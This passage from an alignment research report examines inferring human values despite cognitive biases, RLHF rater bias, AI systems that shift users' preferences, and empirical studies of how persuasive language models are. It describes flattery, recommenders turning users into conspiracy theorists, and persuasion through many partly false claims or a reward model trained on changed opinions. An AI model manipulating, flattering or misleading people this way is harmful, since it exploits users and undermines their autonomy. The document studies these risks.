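But an AI that knows nothing about biases will mistake them for values. If Dana reliably buys boots when a countdown clock is running, random noise can't explain the pattern, so the AI may conclude that she enjoys buying boots in a hurry. It would then still have recorded her vulnerability, but as a preference.

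Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of how preferences lead to behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow areas. Developers may be able to manage this problem if small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred values, but they may not if the resulting errors are large.

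Evans and colleagues gave their model a short list of possible departures from rationality, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and had it infer preferences and biases together. In one test, a person ate at a doughnut shop on two of three trips and at a vegetarian café on the other. A model that did not allow for impatience inferred that he preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a 59% probability that he preferred the café, because he had taken a long route there, apparently to avoid temptation.

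They compared this with the judgement of 50 people, 54% of whom chose the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The comparison also tests agreement with human observers, since the person in the example had no true preferences to check against.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing the biases in advance. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An AI that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might decide that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

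The experiment used twelve kinds of simulated person moving around small grids, where some squares were rewarding and others harmful. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of the twelve also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how a simulated person planned, and the researchers used it to infer rewards from behaviour. They then measured how well an AI would serve each person if it acted on the inferred rewards, with 100% as the best possible score.

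| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is rational with random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last method was the best at predicting what people would do, even though it learned almost nothing about what they wanted. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. We would expect this from the theorem, and it means developers can't use accurate predictions as evidence that an AI has understood someone's values.

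Shah and colleagues were less encouraged by the better methods than one might expect from the table, because the neural network could only approximate planning. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the methods that learned the planner scored between 86% and 89%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That seems too pessimistic given their results, because the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve simulated people and did very badly with some of the noisy ones. A more serious limitation is that each simulated person used the same planner on every grid, whereas Dana may be careful about rent and careless about boots.

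Knowing someone's biases can even reveal values that a rational person's behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, while an optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward. Her choice shows what she wants, but only to an observer who knows that she is optimistic. Keeping an AI ignorant of p can therefore make it worse at learning R.

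### Biases that leave no trace

Sometimes an AI can't tell whether a person is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either pay off or fail. If she notices only half of the successes, an option that pays off 80% of the time will seem to pay off 40% of the time. She will then behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option does pay off 40% of the time, so an observer who sees only her choices can't tell the two apart. In simulations, programs trained to spot the biased user were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

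An observer can detect some biases by interfering with the results of a user's choices. To test for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, the observer can make the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. A biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In the simulations, this test took 16 to 27 rounds. It can't detect the user who misses half of her successes, because she and her unbiased double respond identically to repeated failure.

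Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users, and say that AI systems shouldn't be allowed to fabricate outcomes. The method also gives the observer the information a restricted model is meant to exclude. An assistant that tested Dana this way would disappoint her and learn how she reacts.

### Learning values directly

The theorem doesn't rule out learning values directly, as Gorman and Armstrong advise, but using any direct source of information requires an assumption about how that source relates to what people value.

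The most obvious source is what people say they want. Gorman and Armstrong are wary of it, because people often don't say what they really want. They mention that Netflix once ran a competition based on customers' ratings of DVDs, but later found that what customers watched was more useful for its business. This is weak evidence against ratings, since a company may do better by serving habits that its customers regret. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more basic problem, which is that changing the order of the questions can change what people say about their values. So something like a planner also turns people's values into what they say, and it has its own biases.

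Stated preferences still have an important advantage for a restricted model. Dana can say that she wants three months' rent in savings without revealing anything about boots or countdown clocks. Her assistant only needs to assume that she usually means what she says. Its developers may know that people answer such questions better when they are calm and have time to think, but they can use this to decide when to ask without passing it on to the assistant. But the assistant will be wrong wherever Dana is wrong about herself.

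Asking people about their values directly spares an AI from having to learn their biases first, but this advantage shrinks once the AI can also see what they do, because it can then learn the biases afterwards. Shah and colleagues' highest-scoring method was given people's rewards for some tasks and used them to learn how those people planned. *Dynamic Discrete Choice* makes a similar point about beliefs, which are easier to infer from choices when economists can treat the reward as known, as with a server who gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. If Dana tells an assistant her savings goal and then connects her bank account, the assistant has most of what it needs to work out when she gives in to temptation.

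Written principles are another possible source, even if developers can list only some of them. Some principles would require the AI to know more about biases than others. An AI can put moral values above matters of taste without knowing much about human weakness. Gorman and Armstrong also mention idealising a person's preferences by removing unconscious prejudices and fears, which requires the AI to recognise them.

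Language models may get many of the necessary assumptions from text. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Novels, advice columns and letters are full of these judgements, and a model that learns to predict such writing can learn to make similar ones.

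There is some evidence that language models have learned about human biases. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave language models pairs of answers to questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking rated the biased answer as more biased in 98% of pairs from a small set of questions. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did so in 82% of pairs from a larger set, after the researchers used a few labelled examples to correct its ratings for the types of bias it consistently got backwards.

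This makes language models a promising way round the theorem, but they are poorly suited to building a restricted human model, because judging that a choice was a mistake requires knowledge of the mistake. Treating what people write about each other as a guide to what they value is also a normative assumption, and people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

### When approval stands in for values

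In practice, developers often rely on people's approval. A reward model learns from people's choices between replies, so it has all the problems of inferring values from behaviour. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement higher. It can also score long or confident replies higher if people mistake length for thoroughness and confidence for expertise.

Flattery is the most familiar result. Biechy and colleagues cite research on it from 2022 onwards, and describe how models that optimise for immediate approval repeat users' assumptions back to them. This can become a loop in which the model confirms what the user already believes and she never sees the evidence that would change her mind.

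Horter and colleagues measured what happens when the people doing the rating share a bias. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The number β represents how reliably people choose the better reply. Developers usually give it the same value for every comparison, which treats all mistakes as random noise.

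The researchers turned questions about 29 types of bias into pairs, each with one sound answer and one biased answer. They then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral 7B gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time before ordinary training on the simulated ratings, and less than 2% of the time afterwards. The trained model favoured the biased answers more strongly than the raters did, because a model trained to maximise its score rarely gives the lower-scoring answer.

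Their correction uses a second language model to estimate the probability that a bias affected each choice, and lowers β when that probability is high. If A scores two points more than B, for example, β = 1 implies an 88% chance that the rater will prefer A. With β = 0.1, the chance is only 55%, so the choice is weak evidence about the scores and has little effect on training. An unbiased choice keeps its full weight even when the question is tricky.

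With this correction, the model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, despite training on the same ratings. The improvement depended on how common the bias was:

| Share of ratings favouring the biased answer | Sound answers, ordinary training | Sound answers, with correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The correction reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the second model recognised at least 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for four types where its accuracy was close to chance. As for side effects, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by half a percentage point, which wasn't statistically significant. This is encouraging, but one test can't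 show that the correction left everything else intact, and the ratings were simulated.

The second model works only during training, so a developer could leave it out of the finished product, as they could with the user model that trains a recommender. But to produce a reward model that doesn't share human biases, someone still has to build a model that recognises them.

Horter and colleagues also chose questions where one answer is clearly better. In one famous puzzle, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Probability theory shows they are wrong. Nothing comparable shows whether Dana prefers the gentler savings plan because she is fooling herself or because she would rather save less and keep having dinner with her friends.

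## What happens when the system can change what people want

Dana may also prefer the gentler savings plan because her assistant has spent six months telling her that nobody should feel guilty about a dinner out. So far, this report has assumed that her values R stay fixed while the assistant tries to learn them. If the assistant can change them, a full account of what she wants has to include how her wants would change in response to anything the assistant might do. That account is a response model, which a restricted human model would leave out.

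### A decision process in which the person changes

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

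- S, the states of the outside world, such as the balance of Dana's savings account
- Θ, the cognitive states she could be in, each labelled θ
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and Dana from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score Dana gives a step when she is in cognitive state θ

A person's cognitive state is whatever affects how they judge the system's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. There is good evidence that software can change some of these. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their news feeds changed the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomised study in which people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarised.

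In theory, a DR-MDP separates the two kinds of knowledge. R_θ describes what Dana wants in a given frame of mind, while the part of T that changes θ describes how to put her in it. Carroll and colleagues sketch a way to learn them in separate steps. Developers would learn each R_θ from people who are already in that state, then learn T from records of how people change. If they skipped the second step, the assistant could know what compulsive shoppers want without knowing how to turn Dana into one.

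The separation is slightly less clean than the notation suggests. Carroll and colleagues include only cognitive states that some policy of the system could bring about, so a complete list of Dana's reward functions is also a list of those the assistant could give her. They define R_θ as whatever the best available method would infer from a person in state θ, and they expect it to include biases and passing moods as well as values.

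### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Their main example is a man called Bob and an AI that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob is in one of two cognitive states, natural or influenced. If the AI influences him, he ends the step in the influenced state, and if it does nothing, he ends it in the natural one. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob |
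| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each version's preferences apply in every situation, including those where Bob has become the other version. Natural Bob wouldn't want the AI to show him conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob would want to see them even if he stopped being one. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

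Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by what Bob thinks at that moment. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time does roughly this, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. The AI loses 100 points on the first influencing step, because natural Bob judges it, and gains 100 on every later one.

| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob every time |
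| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

A defender of real-time reward might object that the example's scores are rigged, because if natural Bob really hated the idea, his score for the first step should be low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither version would have a reason to stop adjusting them. They also doubt that we can compare scores given by different versions of a person at all.

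Developers could instead measure what Bob wants at the start and use those preferences as the reward throughout. This is one way to read the common practice of training a reward model and then optimising a system against it. If Bob starts out natural, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, and if he recovers, it pulls him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

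Maximising initial reward can also push people away from their initial state. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Without encouragement, he never tries. An AI that maximises his initial reward encourages him until he becomes a poet, and he then hates it, scoring each step at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him because his initial reward still favours being a poet.

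### Longer and shorter horizons

An AI that looked only one or two steps ahead would have left natural Bob alone. A system's optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its reward, and shortening it can reduce influence in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system with a short horizon can't learn them in training. Influence also tends to reduce reward at first, and a short horizon gives the system less time to make up the loss.

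Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the second point. Their theorem covers a person with one original and one altered cognitive state, in a world where actions have predictable results and the change is permanent. If the altered person yields a higher average real-time reward per step than the system could ever get from the original, every optimal policy changes the person over a long enough horizon.

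A system can gain from changing what a person wants even if the change makes that person only slightly more valuable to it. Suppose a shopping app gets 5 points a day from Dana, would get 6 if she were a compulsive shopper, and would lose 60 points by making her one. The extra point a day makes up for that loss after 60 days.

A short horizon can also make things worse, because the system ignores later harm. If it looks only one step ahead, it will choose a misleading headline that gets a click, even though the reader will trust it less afterward. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon might learn to make people addicted, which takes more than one step. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case and say it's still an open question whether real recommenders have learned such long-term strategies. Their examples illustrate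 how a training objective can go wrong, but don't measure how often this happens.

The training horizon also affects what a system learns about people. Knowing how Dana changes over a month is of little use to an assistant trained on single replies but very useful to one trained on her yearly spending. Developers who want to limit an assistant's response model could start by shortening its training horizon, though they would still have to deal with tricks that work immediately, such as the countdown clock.

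### Eight ways to decide which Bob counts

If no horizon is safe, a better objective might be. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person does the scoring. The last column of the table is this report's deduction from their formulas, not their claim.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What it gets wrong | Must the system predict changes in θ? (deduction) |
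| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please | Yes, beyond a single step |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Ignores earlier objections, so it converts Bob even with one step | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks people in, and can make them miserable | Only where a change in the person alters events |
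| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and still creates the unhappy poet | Yes, under inaction, and where a change alters events |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but θ must develop as it would have without the system | May allow the system to do almost nothing | Yes, for every policy it considers |
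| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still chooses clickbait, and is less capable | No, but it must know the current θ |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and the system may still move the person away from that version | Only where a change in the person alters events |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction | It needs to know which θ are reachable, and to predict changes that alter events |

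Some entries depend on whether changing the person also changes what happens. With Bob, the initial-reward system can look up the score for each action without predicting what the action will do to him. But to produce a poet, it has to predict that encouragement will work.

Final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on human ratings, since people rate a reply after reading it. If the reply flattered them or hid something from them, their rating reflects that.

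Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD ("Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable") as a way to allow good influence without having to define it. A policy qualifies if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing, and if no other policy that meets this condition is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because natural Bob objects to any influence.

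Even unanimous approval can be misleading. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie would like to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI could make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. ParetoUD allows this, since every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But his own score falls from −1 to −5, mostly because he is now anxious. ParetoUD compares the outcomes using each version's preferences, but doesn't account for whether it's worse to be the anxious version. Carroll and colleagues list this result as hard to judge.

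The table is discouraging for a restricted human model, because the three objectives that need the least prediction all have problems: initial reward leads to lock-in, myopic reward leads to clickbait, and privileged reward leads to an argument about who chooses. Constrained real-time reward gave acceptable or nearly acceptable results in all five of Carroll and colleagues' worked examples, but only by taking the default action every time. It also needs the fullest response model, because a system can only be sure it won't change Bob if it knows what would change him. As with the penalties on recommenders described earlier, developers might use that model in training but leave it out of the finished product.

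### Choosing for someone who will change

Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge would energise her, and she would then score nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that depends only on the numbers can lead it to do both. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that behaviour doesn't determine a person's values. Here, even knowing every reward function and every effect of the AI's actions doesn't determine what it should do.

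Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that anyone could list everything relevant in advance, let alone get people to express it as scores.

Philosophers have worked on the same problem in human lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change what people care about in ways they can't foresee by imagining the experience. If that's right, natural Bob can't judge life as a conspiracy theorist well, because he doesn't know what it would be like. Influenced Bob knows more about that life, but the influence produced his opinion of it.

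Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes adding up what a person's past, present and future selves value, with a weight for each. In a simple version that weights the two versions of Bob equally, influencing him is worth 0 points a step and leaving him alone is worth −45, so the AI should influence him. It should leave him alone only if natural Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. The same weights would leave Diana on the couch. To treat them differently, someone has to decide that Bob's change is a corruption and Diana's is an improvement, and the scores provide no basis for that decision.

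### Asking people how they want to change

Bob and Diana might be able to settle this themselves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, whose co-authors include Gorman and Armstrong, distinguish ordinary preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. They think that telling these apart requires knowledge of two further things:

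- **Meta-preferences** are preferences about which preferences to have. Dana might wish she enjoyed saving.
- **Preference-change preferences** are about how preferences form. Dana might be happy to learn to enjoy saving by watching her balance grow, but not by having an assistant frighten her about layoffs.

Franklin and colleagues also use meta-preferences to question the common idea that a person's true preferences are the ones she would have after calm, fully informed reflection. Someone might feel that her true preferences are the ones she has when she is emotional, and a preference for calm reflection is itself a meta-preference. But they don't think a weak meta-preference should automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

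*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) uses this idea to criticise path-specific objectives and penalties on preference shifts, because both can block changes that users would welcome. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that never changed his tastes could not help him start liking them.

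They also distinguish disliking a preference from wanting to lose it. Someone can enjoy a film, wish she didn't, and still not want to stop enjoying it. An assistant that removed Dana's interest in boots because she once called it silly might be going too far.

A DR-MDP doesn't explicitly represent any of this. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another. In principle, this would still keep knowledge of what people want separate from knowledge of how to change them, because knowing that Dana would hate to become a compulsive shopper doesn't tell an assistant how to make her one.

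### Whether meta-preferences require a response model

Dana can tell an assistant many of her meta-preferences, so it can learn them without predicting anything. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred from a user's viewing that she likes 1970s musicals, she can confirm or reject this, and the recommender can treat a rejected inference as an anomaly.

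Some of what people say in this way will reveal weaknesses. A guilty pleasure is something a person enjoys but wishes she didn't, so a list of Dana's guilty pleasures is close to a list of her temptations. Under Gorman and Armstrong's restriction, the list would have to count as knowledge of both her values and her biases.

Acting on meta-preferences is harder than learning them. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing people items that would change their preferences, but it would have to know what the change would be. Their comparison to film ratings suggests an easier method. Ratings warn people about what a film contains, such as violence, and leave them to work out how it might affect them. An assistant could likewise obey a rule against countdown clocks without predicting what a clock would do to Dana.

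This works best for preferences about methods, and works badly when ordinary messages have a slow effect, as with six months of kind remarks about dinners out. Each remark would satisfy any rule about methods, and only a forecast of their combined effect would show that Dana was changing in a way she didn't want.

The system could also change people's meta-preferences. Ashton and Franklin think these are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. But they concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then shift her tastes with her approval. They don't know how easy this would be.

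*Constructive Alignment* turns meta-preferences into mathematical limits on what a system may do. It argues that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and that developers should govern influence instead of trying to avoid it. It divides preferences into layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to abstract values. One limit caps the conflict between these layers over time. If a system's suggestions made Dana work longer hours to support a family she then never saw, that conflict would count against the system. Another caps how much she would regret the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end.

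Bob's case shows why these two limits aren't enough. Once he is a committed conspiracy theorist, his wants, identity and values may agree perfectly, and he regrets nothing. The limit on regret has the same flaw as final reward, since the person who judges the influence is the person it produced. The paper's limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences might catch the problem, but developers would need a response model to check whether a system stays within them.

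### Keeping up with changes the system didn't cause

An assistant may need much less if its only job is to notice that Dana has changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this skill with simulated users whose preferences change after events in their lives. For instance, a user might come to want a different structure in replies that offer emotional support. The model sees only the past conversations and has to pick the reply that suits the user's current preferences, without being told which have changed.

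A model could do well on such a test without knowing how its own replies affect people. It would still benefit from knowing which events tend to change which preferences, for example that people reconsider their habits after a divorce. That knowledge would also be useful to an advertiser.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also tracks changes in preferences without forecasting them. It has a model infer the current reward function from a few examples of recent choices, instead of retraining a reward model whenever preferences shift. The paper proves that the model can correctly identify the reward from choices if it is also given how long people took to make them.

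Response times may tell an assistant more than its developers intend. People usually choose faster when they have a strong preference, so Dana's hesitation would show where she is undecided. *Constructive Alignment* cites research finding that making a choice is most likely to change a person's preferences when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. An assistant that knew where Dana hesitated could therefore guess fairly well where it could influence her, even if nobody had trained it to predict her responses.

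Measuring preferences can also influence them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to change how people express their preferences, so that their answers would better fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Every form of training it tested led to a more accurate reward function. Just rewording the question also helped, though how much depended on the task and the algorithm's assumptions.

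The aim was to change how people reported their preferences, not what they valued. An assistant that sees only Dana's answers can't easily tell these apart. If she starts choosing the stricter savings plan after a change of wording, the new wording may have helped her report what she already wanted, or it may have changed what she wants. To improve her reports without changing her values, developers have to know how wording affects people's answers, so even a careful attempt to learn R can depend on a small response model.

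## Whether modelling populations instead of individuals limits manipulation

An assistant could learn how wording affects people's answers in general without learning anything about Dana. So another way to restrict a human model would be to let a system learn what people in general want, mean and do, but not hold a detailed model of any individual. Dana's assistant would learn that most people want some protection against losing their job, and that many people buy on impulse. It wouldn't learn about the boots, or that her budgets last ten days.

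Modelling populations instead of individuals would be easier to apply than a ban on knowledge of biases, because developers can decline to collect a user's browsing history. It would also rule out emulation, so nobody could test a hundred pitches on a copy of Dana. But this restriction limits manipulation only if manipulation depends on knowing the individual. Researchers have tested part of this premise by giving AI systems personal data and measuring how much more persuasive they become.

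### Personal data in political arguments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest of these tests. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

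The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. Some models were given the participant's initial rating and written explanation. Others were trained on conversations that included this information and nine facts about each person, such as age, education and party. In the third version, a separate model used the same information to choose between possible replies. Across all three, personal data added 0.43 points to the average change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any study.

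Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Points added |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining (estimated from the trend) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be as persuasive as it can | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

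The researchers also tried prompts that focused more on the listener. They told the model either to tie its position to the listener's moral values or to draw out the listener's views before arguing. Both approaches did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a Llama model to make up information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

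This counts against the proposal, because a model that knows nothing about its listener can still change her mind by giving her a long list of claims, more than a third of them wrong. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition, but it comes close to what Akbulut and colleagues call misrepresenting information.

### A reward model trained on changed minds

To make models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations, having measured people's opinions before and after each one. Given the conversation so far, it predicts how much a reply will change the person's mind, whereas reward models usually predict approval.

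The two kinds of reward model can rank the same replies differently. Suppose an assistant is arguing for a new tax and has two possible replies. The first is polite and concedes a lot, so people would rate it 8 out of 10, but it would shift their opinion by only one point. The second lists statistics, so people would rate it 6, but it would shift their opinion by four points. An ordinary reward model would score the first reply higher, while a persuasion reward model would score the second higher.

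At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.63 points on average to models from leading companies, perhaps because their replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from.

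This reward model is a model of how people in general respond. It learned what changes people's minds from thousands of strangers, and it worked on someone who was not among them. Adding personal data made little difference.

The main difference from an ordinary reward model is that the training data is labelled with belief change instead of approval. Developers of a restricted human model could refuse to train on belief-change labels, and an inspector could check that their datasets contain none. But a shop collects a similar label whenever a customer sees a message and then buys something.

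The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the research, treats these labels as hazardous. For later experiments, it released only 24 example conversations. It withholds the rest partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their persuasive effects to train a persuasion model. The second reason concerns knowledge of people in general, which the population-level proposal would allow an AI to have.

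### AI against expert persuaders

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined seven studies published by May 2025, AI and human persuaders were about equally effective. That result is now out of date. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with much stronger human opponents. The models, which the researchers told to rely on information, changed opinions more than every group of people did:

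- by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers
- by 5.6 points more than the top performers in an online persuasion tournament
- by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three of them then returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

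The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the restriction, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

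People in general appear to be swayed by large numbers of claims. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, since whether a listener thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. An AI can exploit both weaknesses without planning around what a particular listener believes. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, questions or the listener's values did no better than those who had relied on facts.

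This suggests limiting how much an AI can write and how fast, a safeguard unrelated to what the AI knows. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and users often want long answers.

The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

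### Studies in which personal data helped

Some smaller studies have found that personal data makes AI more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than unmatched messages.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had a few demographic facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater about two-thirds of the time. Without those facts, its advantage over people wasn't statistically significant. This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it may seem, because finding a significant advantage only with the facts doesn't show that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive.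 Each comparison also involved only 300 people, according to Hölbling and colleagues.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested personalisation in two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Participants read six social media posts asking for donations and divided a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Some posts were written for the reader's own group, one of 24 such as older, religious, right-leaning men. Others were generic or written for a group the reader didn't belong to.

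Personalised posts did better in the second experiment. In the first, the researchers instead found that posts targeting the wrong group did worse. This slightly favours a population-level model, since a system that guesses wrongly about a person may do worse than one that doesn't guess. In both experiments, posts by a language model raised slightly more money than posts by people.

One comparison of advertisements suggests that AI can persuade people with general techniques. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared advertisements that AI and human experts wrote for people with particular personality traits, and participants liked both about equally. When the advertisements instead used principles that work on most people, participants preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. One of these principles was scarcity, which is also how Dana's countdown clock works.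 But the study didn't test personalised advertisements against generic ones, so it doesn't show which kind sells more.

The most worrying result, which is also among the least certain, comes from *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of these conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. When people didn't know about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data. They moved towards it in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without.

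The data may not explain the whole difference. When the chatbot received the data, it was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and it asked fewer questions. Perhaps a more assertive chatbot would have done just as well without any data. In a preliminary test, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when the chatbot had both the data and the instructions, but rarely when it had only one. This shows that the data affected what the chatbot wrote, but not that the chatbot had read anyone's feelings correctly.

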